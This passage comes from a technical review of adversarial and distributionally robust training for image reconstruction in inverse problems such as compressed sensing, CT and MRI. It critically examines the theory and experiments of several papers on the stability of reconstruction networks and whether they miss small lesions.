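Their Conjecture 1 covers random measurement noise too. If $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in each measurement divided by the variance of each coefficient, the gain for a direction with singular value $s$ is

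$$q = t - \sqrt{t^2-\mu}, \qquad t = \frac{1+\mu(s^2+\rho)}{2s}$$

and a one-dimensional convex problem determines $\mu$. This is a conjecture because nobody has justified the step to a single $\mu$ for a general $A$. Krainovic and colleagues prove the result only for denoising, where $A$ is the identity. They tested the general case by adversarially training linear solvers on signals from a 50-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, with singular values that decayed linearly in one test and geometrically in the other. In both, the robust risk after training was essentially the one that the conjecture predicts.

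Without noise, the rule for $\mu$ means that the solver suppresses the weakest directions as long as their combined energy in the data is at most $\epsilon^2$. A perturbation within the budget can then cancel everything these directions contribute to the data.

We can compare this with Theorem 1 on many independent copies of the two-pixel problem (the conjecture needs many dimensions), with a squared budget of 0.01 per copy. The gains from Theorem 1 stay the same. With $a = 0.5$, the weak pixels contribute an energy of 0.25 per copy to the data, well above the budget, so the solver keeps the exact gain of 2, and the worst squared error is 0.04 per copy. Lowering the gain to 1.96, as in Theorem 1, would raise the worst squared error to 0.047, because the perturbation would add to a small error already present on clean data.

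With $a = 0.01$, the energy is 0.0001 per copy, so the solver reduces the gain to 0.01 and nearly ignores the weak pixels. Its worst squared error is 1.01 per copy. Theorem 1's gain of 1.96 gives a worst squared error of 1.38, far better than the 100 from exact inversion but worse than ignoring the weak pixels altogether. (Theorem 1 minimises a loss that includes the clean error, but that error is similar for both solvers here.) The solver switches abruptly between the two regimes. At $a = 0.1$, where the energy equals the squared budget, every gain from 0.1 to 10 gives the same robust risk.

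### Comparison with Tikhonov regularisation

Training with random noise instead of an adversary leads to a third filter. For a linear solver and white images, jittering gives

$$q = \frac{s}{s^2+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the variance of the noise in each measurement, including the noise that was there already. This is Tikhonov regularisation, with $\alpha$ in place of the $2\lambda$ in the earlier formula. The table shows the three filters with their parameters set so that the largest possible gain is 5 in each case.

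| Singular value $s$ | Exact inverse, $1/s$ | Common perturbation, $\min(q, 1/s)$ with $q = 5$ | Separate perturbations, $\min(\mu s, 1/s)$ with $\mu = 25$ | Tikhonov, $s/(s^2+\alpha)$ with $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.92 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

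The filters differ most in the weakest directions. At $s = 0.001$, the common-perturbation filter recovers only 0.5% of the image component but multiplies any noise in that direction by 5. This happens because its penalty depends only on the largest gain, and is the same whether one direction has that gain or a thousand do. On a real scanner, with noise in every direction, the image would be very grainy. Tikhonov regularisation and training against separate perturbations both penalise the gain in each direction separately, so the gain shrinks towards zero in the weak directions.

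Tikhonov regularisation also slightly weakens the strong directions, which both adversarial filters leave unchanged when there is no noise. With random noise, the filter in Conjecture 1 reduces the strong gains too, and it approaches the Tikhonov filter with $\alpha = \rho$ as the budget shrinks to zero. The two filters are similar enough that jittering often comes close to the optimal robust solver, and for denoising jittering matches that solver exactly.

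Such robustness usually costs some accuracy on clean data. Krainovic and colleagues calculate the cost for denoising. If the signal has energy 1 and the noise inside its subspace has energy $N$, the optimal robust denoiser has an average squared error of

$$\frac{N}{1+N-\epsilon^2}$$

when there is no attack. With $N = 0.04$, this is 0.038 for ordinary training and 0.054 for training with $\epsilon^2 = 0.3$, an increase of about 40%. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (2021) derives bounds on this trade-off for other linear inverse problems, and likewise describes robust training as an implicit form of regularisation.

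### Does the solver become exact as the budget shrinks?

A good regularisation method should limit the gains, and its error should vanish as the noise does. A fixed ceiling on the gains would prevent the error from vanishing. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* that adversarial training meets the second requirement for spectral solvers, which have one trainable gain for each singular direction.

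Burger and colleagues work in infinitely many dimensions, where the singular values decay to zero and the gains of exact inversion are unbounded. Each image gets its own worst perturbation of norm at most $\epsilon$. They find no closed formula for the trained gains, but show that a best set of gains exists and is bounded. They also prove that the worst-case error, averaged over the training distribution, goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does, provided the images have finite average energy.

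The proof uses the ceiling from Theorem 1. Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$, the average worst squared error is at most

$$2\Big(\sum_i \Pi_i(1-q_is_i)^2 + \epsilon^2\max_i q_i^2\Big)$$

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the common-perturbation problem with unequal variances and a very large $\lambda$, so its solution is again $\min(r, 1/s_i)$. If we choose $r = 1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, the second term inside the brackets is at most $\epsilon$. The first term involves only directions with $s_i < \sqrt{\epsilon}$, and their total energy shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does. This filter therefore converges, and the trained solver's average worst-case error is no higher. The inequality also bounds the error of Theorem 1's filter against separate perturbations.

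The form of the solver depends on which perturbations are allowed. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* uses changes to the whole data distribution, for example. Burger and colleagues obtain a closed formula by limiting the perturbation to $\epsilon$ in each singular direction separately, so that it can attack all directions at full strength. The best gain is then

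- $1/s_i$ if $\epsilon/s_i \le \mathbb{E}|x_i|$, where $x_i$ is the image's component in direction $i$,
- zero if $\epsilon/s_i \ge \mathbb{E}[x_i^2]/\mathbb{E}|x_i|$, and
- a value between these two otherwise.

For Gaussian components with variance 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the solver applies the exact inverse when $s$ is above 0.125 and discards the component when $s$ is below 0.080. At $s = 0.1$, it uses half the exact gain. This behavior is close to truncated singular value decomposition, a classical method that inverts the strong directions and drops the rest.

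Burger and colleagues analyze the limit of vanishing noise and do not quantify the error at a given budget. They also measure the error against $A^\dagger Ax$, the part of the image outside the null space, where $A^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse. A solver can therefore converge in their sense and still miss everything the scanner does not record.

For perturbations limited in each direction, the convergence result extends to test images from a different distribution than the training images, but only if the training images have some energy in every direction where the test images do. The paper's theorem omits this condition. By the paper's formula, the gain is zero in any direction that never occurs in training, however small the perturbation budget. The trained solver would therefore leave out a detail in that direction even if the scanner recorded it perfectly.

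## Did trained networks withstand attack, and did conditioning matter?

The effect of min-max training on a deep network can only be found by experiment. Raj and colleagues trained and attacked networks for CT and for compressed sensing, where they used images of handwritten digits and celebrity faces. In compressed sensing, the min-max networks had lower errors under attack than networks trained in other ways. The pattern of this advantage differed between two kinds of measurement matrix, which they attribute to conditioning. Their linear theory partly supports this, but the matrices also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

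### The compressed-sensing experiments

The networks had to recover the 784 pixels of a digit from 100 measurements, or the 12,288 colour values of a face from 1,000. Raj and colleagues used two kinds of measurement matrix for each. In the Gaussian matrix, every entry is drawn independently with mean zero and variance $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of measurements, so each measurement is a random mixture of all the pixels. The other matrix consists of $m$ random rows and $n$ columns from a $p$-by-$p$ discrete cosine transform (DCT) matrix, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $p$ is larger than $n$. The DCT is a relative of the Fourier transform that describes a list of numbers by the strengths of cosine waves.

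The condition number is about 2 for the Gaussian matrices. For the cosine matrices, it is 8.9 with the digits and 7.9 with the faces. These values are still mild, since even a complete CT scan had a ratio of 20 in the earlier disc example.

After training, Raj and colleagues attacked each network with projected gradient ascent and averaged the worst errors over test images. They chose the search settings by trial and error and do not report the number of steps or restarts, so it is hard to judge how close the search came to the worst perturbations.

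Their sample images use budgets $\epsilon$ of 1, 2 and 3 for the digits. As estimated earlier, $\epsilon = 2$ is about 7% of the norm of the data with the Gaussian matrix, so the range is roughly 4% to 11%. Much of that norm comes from the black background, which has the value $-1$ and is nearly the same in every image. If we count only the brightness of the digit above the background, $\epsilon = 2$ is closer to 11%. The sample faces use budgets of 2, 5 and 10. If a typical colour value has a magnitude of 0.6, these are about 3%, 8% and 15% of the norm of the data. (All these percentages are estimates, as the paper states only $\epsilon$.)

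### Weight decay and Parseval networks

Raj and colleagues compared min-max training with three alternatives. One was ordinary training, which minimises only the clean error. Another was weight decay, which adds a penalty on the size of the network's parameters:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_x\|f(Ax;\theta)-x\|^2 + \mu\|\theta\|^2$$

Large weights can produce high gains, so the penalty may make a network more stable. But it limits the total size of the weights, not the gain in any particular direction. A layer that copies 100 numbers unchanged has 100 weights equal to 1, so its penalty is $100\mu$ and its gain is 1. A layer with a single weight of 10 has the same penalty but a gain of 10.

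The third alternative, the Parseval network, targets the gain directly. Cisse and colleagues developed it for classification. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can amplify any change to its input, and it is at most the product of the constants of the layers. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Parseval training pushes each layer towards this with the penalty

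$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\sum_{\text{fully connected}} \|W^TW - I\|^2 + \sum_{\text{convolutional}} \Big\|W^TW - \frac{I}{k}\Big\|^2\right)$$

where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $k$ is the size of the convolution's kernel. If $W^TW = I$, a fully connected layer preserves the length of every input. The target for a convolution is smaller because a convolution uses each pixel several times.

A strict limit of 1 on the Lipschitz constant suits classification better than reconstruction. In single-coil MRI, a network that starts from $A^Ty$ and meets this limit could reconstruct the lesion from the earlier example at no more than a tenth of its true strength, because the lesion's data have a norm of only 0.1. The limit was probably loose in practice, because the weight $\beta$ was only 0.00001 and the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size and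 can raise the gain again. Batch normalisation also weakens the effect of weight decay, since halving all the weights before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged.

None of these alternatives uses perturbed measurements in training. Raj and colleagues did not include a network trained with random noise, so we cannot tell whether the adversary achieved more than simple noise would have. They also did not include one trained with perturbations from gradient ascent, which leaves unknown how much robustness is lost by using the adversary network $G$ to speed up training.

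Raj's master's thesis, *Generative models and robustness in deep learning for inverse problems* (2020), applied interval-bound propagation, which needs no adversary. It gives each input a range and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value in the network. If input $j$ can change by at most $r_j$, then output $i$ of a layer can change by at most $\sum_j |W_{ij}|r_j$. The output ranges give an upper bound on the reconstruction error, and training minimises this bound. Raj found that this method took less computation than training against $G$ and gave slightly more robust networks.

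### Results with the two matrices

Min-max training did best under attack with both kinds of matrix, for the digits as well as the faces. However, its advantage over the other methods varied with the budget in different ways:

| | Gaussian matrix | Cosine matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number, digits | about 2 | 8.9 |
| Condition number, faces | about 2 | 7.9 |
| Advantage of min-max training without attack | present | close to zero |
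| Advantage as $\epsilon$ increases | roughly constant | grows |

Raj and colleagues treat all these results as evidence of robustness, but the Gaussian results are weaker evidence than they look. If the gap between two networks stays constant as $\epsilon$ grows, the attack adds the same error to both. So with the Gaussian matrix, the min-max networks were more accurate but, on average, hardly more stable.

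The sample images look more favourable to min-max training. At larger budgets, the ordinary and Parseval networks produced strong artefacts, while the min-max networks produced much weaker ones. However, a few images can differ from the average, and squared error can miss differences that are obvious to the eye. The cosine results are better evidence of stability, because those networks started out about equally accurate and the attack harmed the min-max networks less.

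The paper reports the average errors as curves and mentions no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the gaps would change with different random starting weights. This matters most for the small differences near $\epsilon = 0$.

### Why did accuracy improve without an attack?

By Theorem 1, min-max training either makes a linear solver less accurate on clean data or leaves its accuracy unchanged. A similar argument applies to deep networks on the training images. Ordinary training minimises only the clean error, so if it finds the best weights, no other loss can lead to a lower clean error on those images. The improvement with the Gaussian matrix must therefore come either from better performance on new images or from ordinary training failing to find the best weights.

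Raj and colleagues prefer the former explanation and call min-max training an excellent regulariser. This is plausible because the directions that a random 100-by-784 matrix measures contain only about 13% of a digit's energy on average. The network has to infer the rest from its training examples and could easily overfit them, and the perturbed measurements act as extra training data.

But a regulariser that works in general should also have helped with the cosine matrix, where the clean errors were nearly equal. Perhaps it did, and the accuracy lost in exchange for stability cancelled the benefit, but this cannot be determined from the results. Tuning could also explain the clean improvement. Raj and colleagues chose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the lowest error under attack, but they do not state whether they used separate images for this or how thoroughly they tuned the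 alternatives. They also do not report the number of epochs. Since min-max training begins with a phase of ordinary training, the min-max networks may have trained for longer. Training an ordinary network for the same number of updates would test this, and training with random noise of the same norm as the adversarial perturbations would test whether the clean improvement depends on the adversary.

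Later work with Gaussian matrices found a cost instead. Kouni trained and tested unrolled networks on small grey photographs, with 256 measurements of 1,024 pixels and perturbations from a single gradient step. The table gives the mean squared error of two 10-layer networks on CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Budget $\epsilon$ in training and testing | ADMM-DAD, clean | ADMM-DAD, attacked | ISTA-net, clean | ISTA-net, attacked |
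|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.229 | 0.229 |

The clean error of ADMM-DAD, an unrolled version of the ADMM solver, rose by about 37% between the smallest and largest budgets. The table has no network trained without perturbations, but the one trained at $\epsilon = 0.01$ is a close substitute, because that budget is much smaller than the norm of the ordinary noise in the data, about 0.16. At $\epsilon = 1$, ISTA-net had the same large error with and without the attack. Its output probably barely depended on the measurements, which would make it stable but useless for reconstruction.

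ISTA-net learns an orthogonal transform, while ADMM-DAD learns one with ten times as many outputs as there are pixels. Kouni found that a larger transform lowered the error both with and without an attack. Both networks used the same kind of measurement matrix, so its conditioning cannot explain why training at $\epsilon = 1$ worked for one and not the other.

### Is conditioning the cause?

A random 100-by-784 matrix of the kind used in the Gaussian experiments has singular values between about 1.8 and 3.8, so exact inversion has gains of only 0.26 to 0.55. According to Theorem 1, min-max training with $\lambda = 1$, $\epsilon = 2$ and white images lowers the highest gain from 0.55 to about 0.48 and leaves most of the others unchanged, so it should barely affect stability. This agrees with the constant gap in the Gaussian results if something else, such as regularisation, lowered the error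 by the same amount at every budget.

The growing gap with the cosine matrix also fits the theory, which predicts a larger benefit where singular values are small. The theory also predicts worse performance on clean data, which did not clearly appear. So conditioning is a reasonable explanation, but the matrices differ in at least two other ways.

The cosine and Gaussian matrices also differ in scale. If the cosine matrix is a piece of the usual orthonormal DCT matrix and was not rescaled, its singular values are all at most 1. With a condition number of 8.9, the smallest is at most 0.11, so the highest gain of exact inversion is at least 8.9, compared with 0.55 for the Gaussian matrix. Even with a condition number of 1, the cosine matrix would have gains of at least 1. Its measurements would also be smaller. For an image with no particular structure, their norm would be at most about 36%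 of the norm under the Gaussian matrix, so $\epsilon = 2$ would be more than 20% of the measurement norm instead of 7%. The gap may therefore have grown simply because the same $\epsilon$ was a stronger attack.

The matrices also measure different directions. A Gaussian measurement mixes all the pixels, while a cosine measurement records roughly one wave pattern. Real images have much more energy in some waves than in others, so the random choice of rows determines how much of the image the data contain. That choice also determines which images have nearly the same data, which can make an accurate network unstable regardless of the condition number.

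A better experiment would keep the singular directions of $A$ and change only the singular values. One could train all the networks at condition numbers of, say, 1, 2, 9 and 100, keeping the sum of the squared singular values fixed so that $\epsilon$ stays comparable to the norm of the data. If conditioning is the cause, the benefit of min-max training should grow with the condition number. Conversely, one could give the cosine matrix equal singular values and check whether the growing gap disappears. Raj and colleagues had already replaced two singular values in their linear simulation, so they could have used the same method here.

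The networks start from $A^Ty$, in which each image component is multiplied by $s^2$, where $s$ is its singular value. With a condition number of 8.9, the largest of these factors is therefore about 79 times the smallest. A network may fail to learn such a large correction even without an attack, so it would help to repeat the experiment with an input that scales every measured direction equally.

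No later study seems to have done this experiment on deep networks, but some have examined parts of the question. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022), in *To be or not to be stable, that is the question*, use a triangle-inequality argument like the earlier one for problems with at least as many measurements as pixels and no null space. If every list of pixel values counts as a possible image and a method's largest error on clean data is $\eta$, some perturbation of norm $\epsilon$ raises the error above $\eta$ by at least

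$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} - 2\eta$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, any method with $\eta$ below 4.95 turns some perturbation into an additional error larger than the perturbation itself. The bound depends on the smallest singular value and not on its ratio to the largest, which is another reason to control the scale of $A$.

Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for ordinary least squares in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*. They also found that adversarial training made unrolled solvers less sensitive in several tasks, including compressed sensing. Neither analysis covers the case of 100 measurements for 784 pixels, where most of the image lies in the null space.

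A low condition number does not guarantee stability in such cases. Krainovic and colleagues found that ordinary U-Nets were relatively robust when removing noise from photographs, but more sensitive when undoing blur or reconstructing single-coil MRI scans at fourfold acceleration. Their sample images show visible damage from perturbations with about 3% of the data's norm for blur and 5% for MRI; for noise removal they used 17%. Blur has very small singular values, so its sensitivity is expected. Noise removal and single-coil MRI both have a condition number of 1, but only MRI has a null space. The comparison is not controlled, because the MRI network was larger and reconstructed knees instead of photographs.

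*The Lift Spectrum* (2026) describes a related failure in a single-pixel camera, which records an image through a series of patterns. Reconstructing the image and then outlining the objects in it worked best on noiseless data, but its accuracy collapsed when the data were noisy, and a method that skipped reconstruction did better. The paper rules out ill-conditioning as the cause because the singular values of the camera's measurement matrix are all equal, so reconstruction does not amplify the noise relative to the signal. The noise was random, not adversarial, and the failure was in the outlines, so the result only indirectly supports the same conclusion about reconstruction networks.

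### The CT experiment

The CT experiment is the only medical test in the paper. Raj and colleagues added it for the published version; their February 2020 preprint had only the digits, the faces and the linear simulation. They used anonymised clinical images, 884 for training and validation and 221 for evaluation. From each image they calculated a sinogram with 143 evenly spaced views over 180 degrees. FBPConvNet's task was to turn the streaky filtered back-projection of these views into an image as good as a filtered back-projection of 1,000 views.

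One copy of FBPConvNet was trained in the ordinary way and another by min-max training against an adversary network. When the sinograms of both were attacked, the ordinary network's images had streaks and other artefacts that were mostly absent from the min-max network's images.

The experiment shows that min-max training can suppress visible artefacts in realistic images, but Raj and colleagues present this result only in pictures and report no average worst-case error for CT. They also do not state the perturbation budget or compare the two networks' accuracy on clean data, so min-max training may have blurred fine detail while removing the streaks. They did not compare min-max training with weight decay or a Parseval network. The simulation also seems to have left out photon noise, although the paper calls the task low-dose CT.

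No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) provides the most relevant later measurements for CT, though it tested networks without min-max training. It attacked sinograms from 100 test scans, with 20 steps per attack, and found that several networks were sensitive even though their training data contained simulated photon noise. The learned primal-dual network, an unrolled design, gave the best images from clean data but was the least stable. Learned gradient descent, also an unrolled design, was more stable.

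All the networks reconstructed the same kind of scan, so the conditioning of $A$ cannot explain the differences between them. The perturbed reconstructions still fitted the measurements fairly well, so comparing an image with its data would be a poor way to detect such an attack.

Raj and colleagues name MRI as one of the main applications but report no MRI experiments. Their cosine matrix is only a rough substitute for k-space sampling, and comparing condition numbers cannot predict how much min-max training would help in single-coil MRI, where the condition number is always 1.

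## What other worst cases can a network be trained against?

In Raj and colleagues' method, the adversary can add any small perturbation to the measurements, and the network should still return the same image. Researchers have also used min-max training against small features that a network fails to reconstruct, shifts in the data distribution, and errors in where the scanner samples k-space.

### Small features that the network misses

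The best networks in the 2019 fastMRI challenge, a public competition in accelerated MRI, failed to reconstruct some small abnormalities such as meniscal tears. *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Cheng, Calivá and colleagues, 2020) considers two explanations: undersampling may remove all trace of such a feature, or a weak trace may survive but the network fails to reconstruct it because similar features were rare in training. Further training can help only if a trace survives.

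Their adversary adds a small feature $d$ to the image, which changes the data by $Ad$, and looks for the feature that the network reconstructs worst:

$$\max_{d \in S} \frac{\|M_d\big(f(A(x+d)) - (x+d)\big)\|_2^2}{\|M_d(x+d)\|_2^2}$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed features, and $M_d$ keeps only the pixels of the feature and a five-pixel margin around it. Antun and colleagues also perturbed the image, but they counted a reconstruction far from the original $x$ as a failure. In this attack the correct reconstruction is $x+d$, so the network fails if it still returns $x$. The adversary therefore penalises a network for reacting too little to a small change in the data, whereas the norm-bounded adversary penalises it for reacting too much.

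*Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiments. Each test feature consisted of 10 connected pixels in the central 120-by-120 region of the image. For each slice, the search tried 11 random shapes at random positions and kept the worst. Gradient ascent on the position, with numerically estimated gradients, had been less effective. The training loss was the usual whole-image loss plus 10 times the feature loss above. Testing used only the feature loss, and a value above 0.25 counted as a miss.

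They used single-coil knee scans from the fastMRI dataset, with 34,742 slices for training and 7,135 for validation. They tested a U-Net and I-RIM, an iterative network that had won the single-coil part of the challenge. The table shows the percentage of attacks in which the network missed the feature:

| Network | Training | Fourfold acceleration | Eightfold acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | ordinary | 88.9% | 93.0% |
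| U-Net | synthetic features | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| U-Net | real lesions | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| I-RIM | ordinary | 10.6% | 91.0% |
| I-RIM | synthetic features | 0.014% | 2.9% |
| I-RIM | real lesions | 17.4% | 92.8% |

The 0.014% corresponds to a single slice. Overall image quality barely changed, and the U-Net's PSNR at fourfold acceleration fell from 31.85 to 31.78 decibels. In over 99% of cases the undersampled data still contained a measurable trace of the feature, which supports the explanation that the networks failed to use it.

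The features that the ordinary U-Net misses are not rare. If a network misses a random feature with probability $p$, it misses at least one of 11 with probability $1-(1-p)^{11}$, which reaches 88.9% at $p = 0.18$. Differences between slices can only raise the average $p$, so the U-Net missed at least 18% of random features. The same calculation gives at least 1% for I-RIM. Different designs also seem to share this weakness, since Cheng and colleagues found that features chosen to make the U-Net fail also made I-RIM fail in 89% of cases.

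The results on real lesions are much weaker. A radiologist drew boxes around cysts and around cartilage, bone marrow and meniscus lesions in the knee scans. At fourfold acceleration, training on synthetic features raised the U-Net's average error inside the boxes by about 1% and lowered I-RIM's by about 2%. At eightfold acceleration, it helped the U-Net slightly but did not help I-RIM.

The 4.8% reduction in missed lesions reported in the abstract is relative. It matches a drop from 10.26% to 9.77% in the share of lesions missed by a separate network used to detect lesions in small patches of the U-Net's images. The difference was not statistically significant. The detector also missed 13.9% of the lesions in the fully sampled images, more than in either set of reconstructions, so its miss rate is a poor measure of image quality.

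Calivá and colleagues also trained networks to give extra weight to the marked lesions. This lowered I-RIM's error inside the boxes by about 9% at both accelerations but, as the table shows, gave no protection against synthetic features. They conclude that the synthetic features may not represent real abnormalities well. Random blobs can be generated in unlimited numbers, but they look different from real lesions, which are scarce.

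Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Detail* that newer networks still miss lesions, including E2E-VarNet and two diffusion methods, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Their remedy leaves the reconstruction network unchanged. It starts from the network's image and searches for others that fit the measurements equally well but look as different as possible to a lesion detector. With three images per scan, a second detector found more of the true lesions than in three images from the original methods, without a loss of average precision. If the data fit both a healthy knee and an injured one, this approach can show the doctor both, whereas a network trained to return one image can show only one. However, the test used a detector in place of doctors.

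### Shifts in the distribution of the data

A hospital may lower the X-ray dose or replace a detector, which changes all the measurements at once. Distributionally robust optimisation trains for the worst change of this kind. Let $\mu^*$ be the distribution of the training pairs $(x,y)$. The training problem is

$$\min_f \max_{\mu \,:\, W(\mu,\mu^*) \le \epsilon^2} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\,\|f(y)-x\|_2^2$$

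The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the lowest average squared distance over all ways of moving the pairs in one distribution to those in the other. The allowed distributions form a Wasserstein ball around $\mu^*$. This limits the average over the whole dataset, so the adversary can move some pairs further than others. With 100 measurements, it can move each by $\epsilon$, or leave 99 alone and move one by $10\epsilon$.

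The standard version lets the adversary change images as well as measurements. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee, Brune and Carioni keep the images fixed and let the adversary change only the distribution of the measurements given the image. This covers noise and errors in $A$, the things that go wrong during a scan. It excludes changes to the patient that leave the measurements unchanged.

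The restriction also gives a smaller bound on the worst-case error. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$ and $R$ its ordinary mean squared error. Moving a measurement by a distance $t$ adds at most $Lt$ to the error. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so the worst-case mean squared error is at most

$$\big(\sqrt{R} + L\epsilon\big)^2$$

If the adversary can also move the images, $L$ becomes $\sqrt{1+L^2}$. This makes the penalty term 41% larger for $L = 1$, but only 0.5% larger for $L = 10$, the amplification needed to restore the lesion in the earlier example. Keeping the images fixed therefore barely tightens the bound in the difficult problems where robustness matters most, and its main advantage there is realism.

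Training does not minimise this bound directly. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues prove that the worst case over all allowed distributions equals

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \lambda\epsilon^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu^*}\Big[\max_v \|f(v)-x\|_2^2 - \lambda\|v-y\|_2^2\Big]$$

This replaces the search over distributions with a penalised attack on each measurement, using the same $\lambda$ for all of them. In their experiments they go further and replace the attack with random sampling. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each clean measurement to make a few copies $v$, and for a given $\lambda$ it minimises an average over images of, in essence,

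$$\lambda\tau\log\mathbb{E}_v\exp\left(\frac{\|f(v)-x\|_2^2}{\lambda\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a smoothing constant. If $\lambda\tau$ is large, this is close to the average error over the copies, which is ordinary jittering. If it is small, the copy with the largest error dominates.

An earlier version came close to jittering, because the adversary in effect only chose the noise level. *Perturbation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization for Inverse Problems* (Van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) allowed the adversary only Gaussian noise of unknown variance, and trained a 2-by-2 matrix to undo a doubling of both pixels. The exact inverse has 0.5 on the diagonal, and training gave 0.442 and 0.450, with about 0.04 off the diagonal. The adversary chose noise with a standard deviation of 0.28. For the paper's images, whose pixels are uniform between 0 and 1, the best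 linear solver for ordinary noise of that size has 0.444 on the diagonal and 0.039 off it.

The 2026 experiments include a linear solver that learns differentiation by recovering a 64-point signal from its running sum. The signals were mixtures of 5 or 10 sine waves, and the singular values of the trained matrix dropped sharply after the 5th or 10th, as in truncated singular value decomposition. Raj and colleagues' theorem gives capped gains instead because it concerns white images, which have energy in every direction. The sine-wave signals lie in a small subspace, and gains outside it can only amplify errors, so the solver removes them.

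The CT experiments used the 2DeteCT dataset of experimental scans, with 3,500 samples for training and 750 each for validation and testing. A U-Net cleaned up 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images made by filtered back-projection from 3,600 angles, with 956 detector readings per angle. One copy was trained with the robust loss on clean data, and another with the ordinary loss on data with simulated photon noise, at 1,000 photons per reading. Both were tested at counts from 1,000 down to 30, which raises the relative noise of an unobstructed ray from about 3% to 18%.

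The two networks performed similarly at 1,000 photons. As the count fell, the ordinary network's images lost structure and filled with noise, while the robust network's error grew more slowly. But the ordinary network was trained at only one noise level, so training it on a range of photon counts would have made the comparison fairer. The ordinary network appeared more stable than the robust one when random noise perturbed its input, but according to the paper, this was because it returned a similar blurred image for every input.

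The experiment also provides little evidence about adversarial perturbations. The sinogram has 3.4 million readings, so random noise typically has only about 1/1,850 of its norm along any one direction. Training used four noisy copies of each measurement, which are very unlikely to include anything near the worst perturbation. No test used projected gradient ascent. The scan has more than three readings per pixel, so the experiment also does not test undersampling.

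### Errors in the sampling of k-space

An MRI scanner steers through k-space with magnetic field gradients, and small timing errors make it sample slightly different positions than intended. In *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, Wattad, Shor and Bronstein train networks against harmful changes to the sampling pattern. For radial scans, which sample along lines through the centre of k-space, a single gradient step changes the positions $u$ to

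$$u' = u + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_u \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the reconstruction error. Every coordinate of every sample moves by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the error. Cartesian scans record whole lines on a grid, so the adversary instead changes which lines the scan includes. It flips eight entries in a list of 320 lines, of which the scan normally records 80. Training uses perturbed data about half of the time, and the strength of the perturbation rises over the first four epochs and then falls to zero.

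The experiments compared this method with random changes to the sampling pattern, noise added to the image, and ordinary training. They used a U-Net and a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. All the networks trained on fastMRI brain scans at fourfold acceleration. The test set was M4Raw, a collection of brain scans from low-field scanners, which have weaker magnets. The table shows the average change in PSNR on M4Raw, in decibels, compared with ordinary training:

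| Sampling | Network | Worst-case sampling | Random sampling changes | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Transformer | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| Cartesian | U-Net | +0.10 | −0.46 | −1.50 |
| Radial | Transformer | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.13 |
| Radial | U-Net | +0.41 | +0.57 | +0.58 |

Worst-case training helped slightly in three of the four cases. The largest gain was 0.41 decibels, or a 9% lower mean squared error. Random changes did better than worst-case ones in both radial cases. The paper concludes that changes to the sampling pattern consistently improved results on the new scanners, but the negative entries show that they sometimes made results worse. On fastMRI itself, worst-case training reduced performance by up to 0.3 decibels. Letting the network learn its own sampling pattern made a much larger difference on M4Raw, up to 4.4 decibels for the radial U-Net without any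 perturbations.

It is also unclear whether the adversary protects against sampling errors. For both training and testing, Wattad and colleagues combined the coils' images into one and simulated the undersampled scan from it, so the test scans followed the intended sampling pattern exactly. The test scans differed from the training scans in noise and contrast, so any gains that are not due to chance come from general regularisation. A direct test would add realistic timing errors to the simulated scan.

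### Which of these worst cases occur in a scanner?

Shifts in the noise distribution are the most realistic of the three. Dose and photon count vary from scan to scan, and an adversary that can change only the distribution of measurements given the image can produce exactly such changes. Small, unusual features are also common in real patients, but ten random connected pixels are a crude imitation of a torn meniscus. The worst-case sampling pattern is the least realistic, because a timing error usually shifts many neighbouring samples together, while the sign step can push adjacent samples in opposite directions. Wattad and colleagues state that they did not intend it to simulate any particular fault.

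All three omit other common errors, such as those in estimated coil sensitivities. Multi-coil networks often estimate these sensitivities from the data, and *UEPS* (2026) reports that the estimates become less reliable on unfamiliar scans and can cause errors in the image. In principle, the distributional adversary could include this estimation error in $A$, but none of the experiments tested this.

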